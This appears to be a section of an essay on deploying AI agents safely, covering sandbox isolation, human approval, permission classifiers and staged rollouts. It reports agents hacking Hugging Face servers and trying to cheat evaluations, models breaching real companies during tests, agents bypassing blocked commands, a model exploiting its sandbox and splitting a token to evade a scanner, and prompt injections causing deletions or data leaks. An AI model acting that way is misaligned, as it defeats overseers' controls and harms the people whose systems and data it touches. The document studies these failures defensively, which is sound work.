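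The agents then ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many were trying to learn how the test would score them so they could cheat on tasks they couldn't solve.

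Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But Greenblatt (2026) notes that their agreed scope did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The account of which barriers failed therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings.

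OpenAI also had warnings. According to its technical report, in late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the security tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop. The package service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI detected further suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on.

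OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made that estimate itself, after it knew what to look for.

A company that uses an agent for invoices is unlikely to see anything this dramatic. The main model was an unreleased prototype, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI says ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness can reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. But few companies test their isolation as thoroughly as an AI developer that expects its models to attack it.

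The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An ordinary agent that can't finish its job by permitted means may look for others. Testers can check for this by giving an agent a task that its permissions make impossible and seeing whether it stops and reports the problem. For example, they could ask the invoice agent to repair a table that its account can't change.

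OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests involving a third-party environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Paganini's *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (2026) says the tests were supposed to run in isolated environments with fictional targets. But a "configuration error" had left internet access open, according to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

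The barrier that Anthropic relied on was therefore missing from the start. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it only in July. Willison (2026) quotes the company's count of six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Isolation may have failed more often than that, because the internet could also have been open in runs where the model didn't break into anything. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that OpenAI has described other incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

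For most organisations, a wrong sandbox setting is probably a greater risk than an agent that discovers an unknown flaw. Wrong settings are also much easier to find. A tester can run a short script inside the sandbox that tries to open a public website, connect to the live database and read another agent's files. If any attempt succeeds, the sandbox is less isolated than the organisation thinks.

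For connections that the sandbox allows on purpose, the tester should instead check what the service at the other end can reach, since the package service was also a permitted connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic has revised its designs after failures along permitted outbound paths. These tests also need repeating because, as OpenAI points out, several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open an unintended gap.

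### Preparing a change and committing it

One objection to restrictions like these is that they can prevent the agent from doing the work the organisation gave it write access to do. An agent that can't change the live system can't fix it, and the reports of sandboxes blocking ordinary work show that this problem occurs in practice.

The objection is weaker once we separate preparing a change from committing it. Most of an agent's work is preparation, such as reading logs, trying repairs and running tests, and it can usually do this on a copy. Only the last step has to change the live system, and the agent doesn't need to carry out that step itself. The invoice repair could go like this:

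1. The agent works on a copy of the billing table, where it can change or delete anything.
2. It produces a list of the rows it wants to remove, along with what each row contained.
3. A short, ordinary program checks the list against fixed rules. For example, the list may contain no more than 100 rows, and an identical copy of each row must remain.
4. The program checks that none of the rows has changed since the agent copied the table.
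5. It then deletes the rows from the live table and stores them elsewhere for a week.

Only the program in the last three steps has the password that allows deletions from the live table, and the model can't alter that program. An organisation can also require a person's approval before the final step.

Step 4 matters because a live system keeps changing while the agent works. If a customer pays one of the duplicate invoices an hour after the agent made its copy, deleting that invoice would remove the record of a payment, even though the deletion was right when the agent proposed it. The program should reject that row and send it back to the agent.

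The program can't catch every mistake. For example, two identical rows might record two genuine orders for the same thing, and the list would still pass. But a person could restore the rows from storage, which wouldn't be possible if the agent had deleted them directly with no backup. The arrangement also removes the need to predict every bad command, because the agent can run any command on the copy.

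The same separation already exists in some kinds of work. A coding agent can propose a pull request instead of changing the live code, and an email agent can save a draft. In both cases, the agent does nearly all the work before anything takes effect.

This separation is difficult for some tasks. In a conversation with a customer, each message depends on the reply to the last one, so an agent can't prepare the whole exchange in advance. It can draft one message at a time, but checking every draft before it is sent makes the customer wait. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and an agent may have to experiment on the live system to find them. If reading a confidential file is itself the harm, checking the agent's later actions can't prevent it.

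Emergencies are the hardest case, because waiting can do more damage than a wrong repair. If a website is down, the business keeps losing sales while the agent works on a copy. The organisation can decide in advance which live actions are safe enough to take in an emergency without preparation. An agent on call at night might be allowed to restart a server or switch to a spare one, but not to delete and rebuild an environment, as Kiro did at Amazon.

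## Human approval

Fixed limits can't stop every harmful action, because an agent may need the same permission for its proper work. Many organisations therefore keep a person involved, but people use "human in the loop" for several quite different arrangements. The developer with the invoice agent could:

- approve each action, so that every query waits for her click
- approve a plan, then let the agent carry it out
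- review the finished work, such as the repaired script and a list of deleted rows
- watch the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong

Only per-action approval requires a person to sign off on a particular deletion before it happens. A plan to "remove the duplicate invoices" may not name the rows, and an agent can depart from its plan. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after it hit a credential mismatch, so a plan written at the start would probably not have mentioned the deletion. Reviewing finished work comes too late to prevent irreversible damage. Interrupting the agent helps only if the person can act before the damage is done. Summer Yue couldn't use her phone to stop her agent while it was trashing her email, and PocketOS's agent deleted the volume with a single request.

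### What an approver needs

Approval can stop a harmful action only if the approver sees its real effect, understands it, has time to think and can refuse.

The text of a command often doesn't show its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which removes old build files and rebuilds a program. A settings file in the project determines what the command removes. In one workspace it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its entire history, but the approval prompt would look the same in both. Grigorev had this problem with `terraform destroy`, because the danger was in the state file rather than the command.

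An approver can also see an action accurately and still not realize that it completes a forbidden series of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows that tool and that recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To spot the problem, the approver has to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

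In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide from a short description and 33 to 39 seconds when they also had the agent's history. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 tool calls would take more than nine hours.

Finally, people have to be able to refuse an action, and the agent must not be able to get around the refusal. Each refusal delays a developer who has a target for merged pull requests. When a command was blocked, some of the database agents that Kaya and colleagues tested deleted the rows another way. Hossain and colleagues recommend tying each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient, and checking again if any of them changes after the person agrees.

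### One dangerous command among many

The largest test of whether people stop dangerous actions comes from Anthropic, which sells an alternative to human approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, whatever the tester clicked.

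The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. In auto mode, a model called a classifier allows or blocks each action in place of the person. It stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed.

The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, when they would have stopped about 16 if they had been as good at catching these as the rest. Adding a person to the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so the person was not much of a backup.

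A second human reviewer doesn't solve the problem either. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them catches a given command is

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%.

It would take about 15 such reviewers to match the classifier. Colleagues' mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, since they share habits and each may assume the other has looked. A rule like Amazon's peer review for production access could still be useful, because a reviewer who gets few requests and takes them seriously may catch far more than 13.6%. But its value depends on how carefully each person looks, which a second signature doesn't guarantee.

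### Fatigue and its limits as an explanation

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to approval requests as they receive more of them. Anthropic reports that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while a classifier's blocking rate stayed flat.

The fall is plausible, but the post doesn't give the number of testers in each group or explain how the company chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it appeared after a fixed time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, and some of the fall would reflect differences between the testers rather than fatigue.

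Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session. Reducing the number of prompts would therefore not be enough by itself.

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use; in an earlier post, it reported 93%. Neither figure shows that people are careless, because if one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which may mean that they think harder about plans or that plans more often contain something they dislike.

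Users' choice of settings is better evidence that they don't value the permission prompts. Anthropic says that 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### How far to trust the tester study

With 1,053 people, chance isn't a serious concern, but the testers had little to lose, which is a larger problem. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and may have assumed that nobody would let them break anything. A developer with a real customer database might check more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and real developers don't get that reminder with each prompt.

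The study may also have been easy for the classifier. If the substituted command was unrelated to the tester's task, the classifier could often have caught it by comparing the two. Agents' real mistakes are harder to catch this way because they usually look like part of the task.

Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and published the results while announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. It also benefits when agents run longer without interruption. I expect an independent repeat would find a smaller gap, but 13.6% and 89% are so far apart that the gap probably wouldn't disappear.

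Anthropic's evidence from real sessions is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database.

These percentages include only flagged sessions. Suppose that, out of every 100,000 sessions in each mode, the pipeline flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then appear in 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

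### How the classifier decides, and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the classifier's design. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that only read, along with edits to files inside the project.
2. A fast model gives a yes-or-no answer on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the fast model objects, a second pass reasons through the case at more length and makes the final decision.
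4. If the second pass blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the results of its tools. The agent's commentary therefore can't influence the classifier's decisions, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or made it up.

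Anthropic measured both passes on actions by its own employees' agents and on invented attempts to steal data:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts false alarms from 85 to 4 per 1,000 harmless actions, which makes the system tolerable to use. But with it, the system lets through more than twice as many real overeager actions as with the first pass alone. A company whose agent works on a payment system might reasonably prefer to use only the first pass.

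The 17% figure is the most relevant to accidents, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request but hadn't mentioned overwriting its history.

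Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and after repairs the classifier's miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this isn't the rate to expect on real work. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that the classifier missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

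In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the classifier's effect, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The test provides better evidence about OpenAI's Codex, where an automatic reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users but wanted more independent confirmation.

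### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer who reads an agent's code closely may still approve its actions with little review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved each of seven types of action, including running destructive commands and changing production settings, without close review.

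Of the 105 people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 65 of the other 97 (67%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. Dropping a database table during a repair may leave no trace in the repaired code, so even an excellent code review can miss it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more casually, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey doesn't establish that learning about incidents makes people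 careless, because it measured both things at once and may have missed some other difference between the groups.

Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of what changed) were less likely to approve destructive commands or production changes without checking them closely. Diffs may help by giving people something definite to check, although careful people may simply be more likely to read them.

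The survey has limits. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and automated ones. Respondents also reported their own habits, and approving an action without close review isn't always a mistake. A developer may have good reason to let an agent fetch a public web page, and internet access and connected tools were the type of action respondents most often approved this way.

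Few of these developers could find out later what they had approved. Only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen leads to better decisions. They assigned 80 volunteers to four designs, 20 to each, and gave everyone 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful. Each design added something to the one before:

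| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last screen would show the user's restriction to summary totals, in the user's own words. Below that, it would show that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. Each claim would link to the recorded events so that the reviewer can check it. The screen would not include a judgment on whether the action breaks the rule.

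Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is less certain that the consequence screen improved on the full log. After adjusting for the type of task and other differences, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When harm depended on several linked steps, the two screens did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

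People also refused harmless requests slightly more often with the better screens. This rate matters because a screen that scared people into refusing everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests.

These rates don't show how often working developers would approve harmful actions. The volunteers were unpaid and had nothing else to do, and half the requests they saw were harmful. Someone who has seen 200 harmless requests in a row will probably read the next one less closely, whatever the screen looks like. Even in the study's favourable conditions, volunteers with the best screen approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

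### From approving to interrupting

As many people gain experience with an agent, they manually approve fewer of its actions and interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder reports that this share rose to more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of work steps. Anthropic attributes this to new users checking each step in advance, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

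This may be a sensible way to supervise. Watching for trouble takes less effort than answering every prompt, and someone who has used an agent hundreds of times should be better at noticing when it is making a mistake. But people who kept using the tool for 750 sessions may also have trusted it more from the start, and more interruptions don't necessarily mean people catch more dangerous actions.

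In the survey of developers, 57% of respondents watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Interrupting seems well suited to an agent that is spending hours on the wrong approach. But people may not have time to react if an agent deletes a database in one call, and nobody is watching when it runs overnight.

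### Asking rarely, or not asking at all

These results are a strong argument against requiring approval before every command. A better defence of approval is that organisations have asked people the wrong question far too often. A person could give every request proper attention if the agent asked only before rare, irreversible actions and showed what each would do.

In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, about 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent with that average rate would ask for approval of irreversible calls 8 times in 1,000 calls. At 33 seconds each, the answers would take less than five minutes. An agent that mostly answers customers would have to ask far more often.

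A person may also know things that no classifier receives, for example that the auditor left the firm last week or that a customer is disputing one of the "duplicate" invoices. Developers seem to want this kind of approval. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

Defenders of automated checks can reply that nobody has shown human approval works when requests are rare. The testers caught only about 17% even before they had seen many prompts, and the volunteers with the best screen still made many mistakes. The approver that let no harm through in the rebuilt incidents was simulated. A classifier also doesn't get tired and can check every action at any hour.

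Automated checks can also use better evidence than a person usually gets. Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records its effects and gives a short report to another model, which can block the command before it takes effect. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command had hidden harmful effects, each paired with a harmless version. They report that Caper blocked the command in 84.3% of the harmful tasks and only 1.0% of the harmless ones. Without Caper's report on each command, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones because it couldn't distinguish them from the harmful ones.

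Caper's developers also built its test, which included no attacker who adapted to the check. Like YoloFS, Caper can't undo effects on outside services, such as a sent email. As a result, the actions that most need a careful decision are often ones an automated check can't safely try first.

I think automated checks are better for routine commands, because the alternative in practice is a tired person clicking "approve", or no check at all. For irreversible actions on live systems, I would have both a person and the classifier check the action, but only where fixed limits aren't enough and the approval screen shows what the action will do. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its own study suggests that most people would do this badly unless something about the task made them look harder.

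Hossain and colleagues propose that a person review the cases their monitor can't settle because records are missing, and that the person be told what evidence is missing. The monitor tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rules. With one agent, it cut the harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. It blocked much more legitimate work when some of the records it needed were missing.

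An organisation that relies on approvers can test them by occasionally replacing a real request with a dangerous one that can't run, as Anthropic did, and counting how many people refuse. The replacements should look like mistakes the agent could plausibly make, such as the right deletion on the wrong database. If approvers miss most of them, the organisation shouldn't count their approval as protection for the live system, and should either remove the agent's permission to take the action or make the action reversible.

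## Staged rollout

An agent that has passed its tests and works within firm limits can still fail in ways nobody thought to test. Organisations therefore often widen an agent's use in steps, taking each step only if the last one went well. Each step gives the agent more customers or traffic, or more authority to act without a person.

### Traffic and authority

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users or machines first and keep the rest on the old one until they have seen the results. This is called a canary release, after the canaries that miners once carried to warn them of gas.

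Staging by authority works differently. The retailer with the refund agent could use four stages:

| Stage | What the agent does | Who issues the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Handles real requests, but software only records the refunds it proposes | Staff, who don't see the proposals |
| Suggestions | Shows its proposals to staff | Staff, with their own accounts |
| Approved actions | Issues each refund after a person agrees | The agent |
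| Unattended actions | Issues refunds within fixed limits | The agent |

Moving from suggestions to approved actions greatly increases the risk, even though it may save staff only a few clicks, because the agent now needs a credential that can move money. If it can get around the approval screen, it can already act unattended. The retailer can prevent this by having the payment system refuse any refund that lacks a record of approval.

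Limiting how many customers an agent serves may not, by itself, limit the damage it can do. Suppose a retailer with 100,000 customers lets an agent serve 1% of them, but the agent's database credential gives it write access to every customer's record. One bad command can still delete all 100,000 records.

Serving fewer customers makes the agent less likely to delete the customer table. If it does so once in a million tasks, the chance of losing the table within a year is about 0.7% at 20 refunds a day and 52% at 2,000. But the loss is just as large whenever it happens, and a short trial with 1% of customers will almost certainly not reveal the fault. The retailer would then expand the agent's use with the same credential.

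The solution is to expand the credential's permissions in stages too. A database rule can restrict the agent's account to the 1,000 customers in the trial, and the daily refund limit can start low and rise with each stage.

### What a stage needs

The retailer should be able to stop the rollout after any stage. To do so, it needs a measured outcome, a threshold set in advance, enough cases to compare the two, and a way to return to the previous setup.

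The retailer should judge the rollout by the number of wrong refunds, which it can find by checking payments against orders. Complaints are a poor substitute, since a customer who receives too much money may not complain. The share of proposals that staff approve is also a poor measure, because most testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through.

The threshold could be any payment to the wrong account, or more than a certain number of small mistakes. To reverse the rollout, the retailer needs staff who can still process refunds by hand and credentials it can revoke quickly.

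The number of cases is easy to underestimate. Suppose one task in 2,000 is harmful and tasks are independent. The chance that a stage of n tasks includes at least one harmful task is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ.

This is the same arithmetic as the bound on clean test runs, but here it helps to plan the length of a stage:

| Tasks in the stage | Chance of at least one harmful task | Time at 20 tasks a day | Time at 2,000 tasks a day |
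|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 25 days | A quarter of a day |
| 2,000 | 63% | 100 days | 1 day |
| 6,000 | 95% | 300 days | 3 days |

A 500-task pilot would therefore miss this fault almost four times out of five. At full traffic, the fault would cause about one harmful refund a day.

The table also shows a conflict between safety and speed. Serving 1% of customers exposes few people to mistakes, but reaching 6,000 tasks takes most of a year. Shadow mode largely avoids this conflict because the agent can work on every request without acting on any of them. Staff still issue the refunds, so a program can compare their decisions with the agent's proposals, and a person needs to examine only the differences. A live stage of 6,000 tasks would cause about three harmful refunds on average, while a shadow stage of the same size would cause none.

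These numbers hold only if somebody recognises every harmful refund. If the comparison catches only half of them, the retailer needs about 12,000 tasks for a 95% chance of finding one. A strict threshold can also reject a good agent. If the retailer stops the rollout at the first harmful refund in 6,000 tasks, it has about a 26% chance of stopping an agent that makes only one per 20,000 tasks on average.

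Shadow mode misses some faults. The agent never sees the result of a refund it only proposed, so it can't realistically continue a task that depends on that result. If no request reaches the payment provider, testers can't see whether the agent would pay twice after a timeout. Shadow mode also requires that the agent have no stray token that would let it act on the live system.

### The CrowdStrike update

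On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its Falcon security software. Microsoft estimated that this affected about 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Hospitals and airlines were among the organisations with major disruptions. The outage is an example of what can happen when a company skips staging, though no AI agent caused it.

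CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the company's main program went first to its own employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But the faulty update was "Rapid Response Content", a file of new patterns for the program to look for, and such files did not go through those stages.

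CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a feature released that February. The feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Early updates accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never checked for the missing value. The July update was the first to require a particular value there, so the program tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of its data, which crashed Windows.

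CrowdStrike had released four updates for this feature in March and April without trouble. The company cites those successes as one reason it trusted the July update, although none of the earlier four had used the 21st field. A good record is weak evidence about a change that does something new. Similarly, a year of correct refunds wouldn't show that an agent is safe with a new tool that can delete accounts.

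A canary release to a few test machines would very probably have revealed the fault, because computers crashed soon after loading the file. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

The company has since added the missing stages. New content starts with a canary test and then goes to larger and larger groups of machines, which CrowdStrike calls rings. After each move, CrowdStrike waits to collect data, and it can withdraw an update that causes problems. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that customers can now set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or keep a particular version of the content. CrowdStrike doesn't report how many faulty updates the rings have stopped.

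Agents can fail this way too, for example if a new version of a tool breaks every request. A canary release should catch that quickly, but it is much less likely to catch a wrong refund that happens once in 2,000 tasks and looks like a correct one.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic widened access to its browser agent in steps. The agent, now called Claude in Chrome, can read pages, click links and fill in forms with the user's existing logins. Anthropic published results from simulated prompt injection attacks at each step:

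| Step | Who could use the agent | Attack success with safeguards | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 11.2% | 123 cases from 29 scenarios |
| Beta, November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans | 0–0.3% (newest models) | Stronger attacks from professional testers |

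Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that attacks on the agent succeeded 23.6% of the time before the company added new safeguards and 11.2% of the time afterward. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such an agent was a good idea.

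The pilot limited what the agent could do as well as who could use it. Claude normally asked before it bought something, published something or shared personal data, and Anthropic blocked it from financial sites. The 11.2% figure comes from an experimental mode with fewer confirmations. By the general release, Claude by default approved actions it judged safe, after a similar change in Claude Code.

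The figures in the table come from different tests, so they don't show a steady fall from 11.2% to nearly zero. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that on the newest test, attacks on Opus 4.5 with the strongest safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7% of the time. On the November test, Anthropic had reported 1.4% for the same model with its improved safeguards. The company has also changed some of its methods, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole difference. But a customer who relied on the 1.4% could have badly underestimated the risk from a determined attacker.

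Comparisons within one test are better evidence of progress than comparisons across tests. On the newest test, attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, both without extra safeguards. With the latest safeguards, none succeeded against Opus 5.

It is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed to this, because Anthropic trains its models on attacks from its own automated systems and outside testers as well as from real-world monitoring. Its announcements don't give the number of pilot users whom attackers targeted or harmed. The pilot's clearest benefit is that it limited the agent to 1,000 people, rather than every subscriber, while more than a tenth of the test attacks still worked.

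### OpenAI's long-running model

In mid-2026, OpenAI found failures during limited internal use of a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's existing tests had missed them, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the task's public instructions, which asked for a pull request on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could post on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked a request because it contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran.

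OpenAI responded in several steps:

1. It paused access to the model.
2. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session.
4. It replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards.
5. It restored limited access under continued monitoring.

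OpenAI says the safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour in the replays and that everything they missed was low-severity. In one miss, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. The company also reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks after it restored access.

A good stage works much like this, with few users, close monitoring and a real pause. The case is weaker evidence that the new safeguards caused the improvement, because OpenAI changed the model and its monitoring together and replayed situations it had already studied. It also had no comparison group using the old version over the same weeks.

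The pull request also shows that reversing a stage doesn't undo everything the agent did. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other people had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. This did no obvious harm, but if the agent had published a customer list, people could have copied it just as quickly.

A staged rollout protects only the uses that go through the stages. The attack on Hugging Face came from hacking tests that were not part of the rollout. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published about a week after the attack, describes how the company then examined its research workloads one by one before deciding which could resume. The company estimates that monitoring now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

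### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rolled out its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages, expanding both who could use it and what it was allowed to do. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then go through a restricted period before more employees could use it as a coding agent.

OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Much like shadow mode, this let the company see how the model might behave before giving it the work. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. It still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, and OpenAI cautions that customers use models differently than it does.

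The public release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI is limiting Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, with a programme for defenders to follow, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A monitor can pause or stop any user's task if it looks unauthorised.

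Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the first stage as a chance for businesses to fix vulnerabilities. That head start can be useful even if OpenAI learns nothing new about the model. However, a stage of a few days can reveal only faults that are common and obvious enough for someone to notice in that time. Announcing the next step in advance also makes stopping more awkward, although OpenAI had already delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen its safeguards.

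None of these accounts compares a staged deployment with an unstaged one. A fair comparison would randomly assign many similar teams about to deploy the same agent to either use stages or not, then count the harm in both groups, including harm during the stages. The accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI show that limited use can reduce exposure and reveal faults, but they don't show how much harm staging prevents overall.

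### When early stages mislead

One objection to staging is that early results may not apply later, because the users, tasks and attackers change as an agent's use grows.

Early users are often unrepresentative. Anthropic wanted pilot users whose setups weren't safety-critical or sensitive, and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. These were sensible ways to limit harm, but they meant Anthropic could learn little from the pilot about riskier use. Suppose an agent causes harm in one of every 200 complicated tasks and never in simple ones. If 10% of ordinary tasks are complicated but only 2% of the pilot's tasks are, the harm rate is one in 2,000 in ordinary use and one in 10,000 in the pilot. A pilot of 6,000 tasks would then have a 45% chance of including at least one harmful task, compared with 95% for the same number of ordinary tasks.

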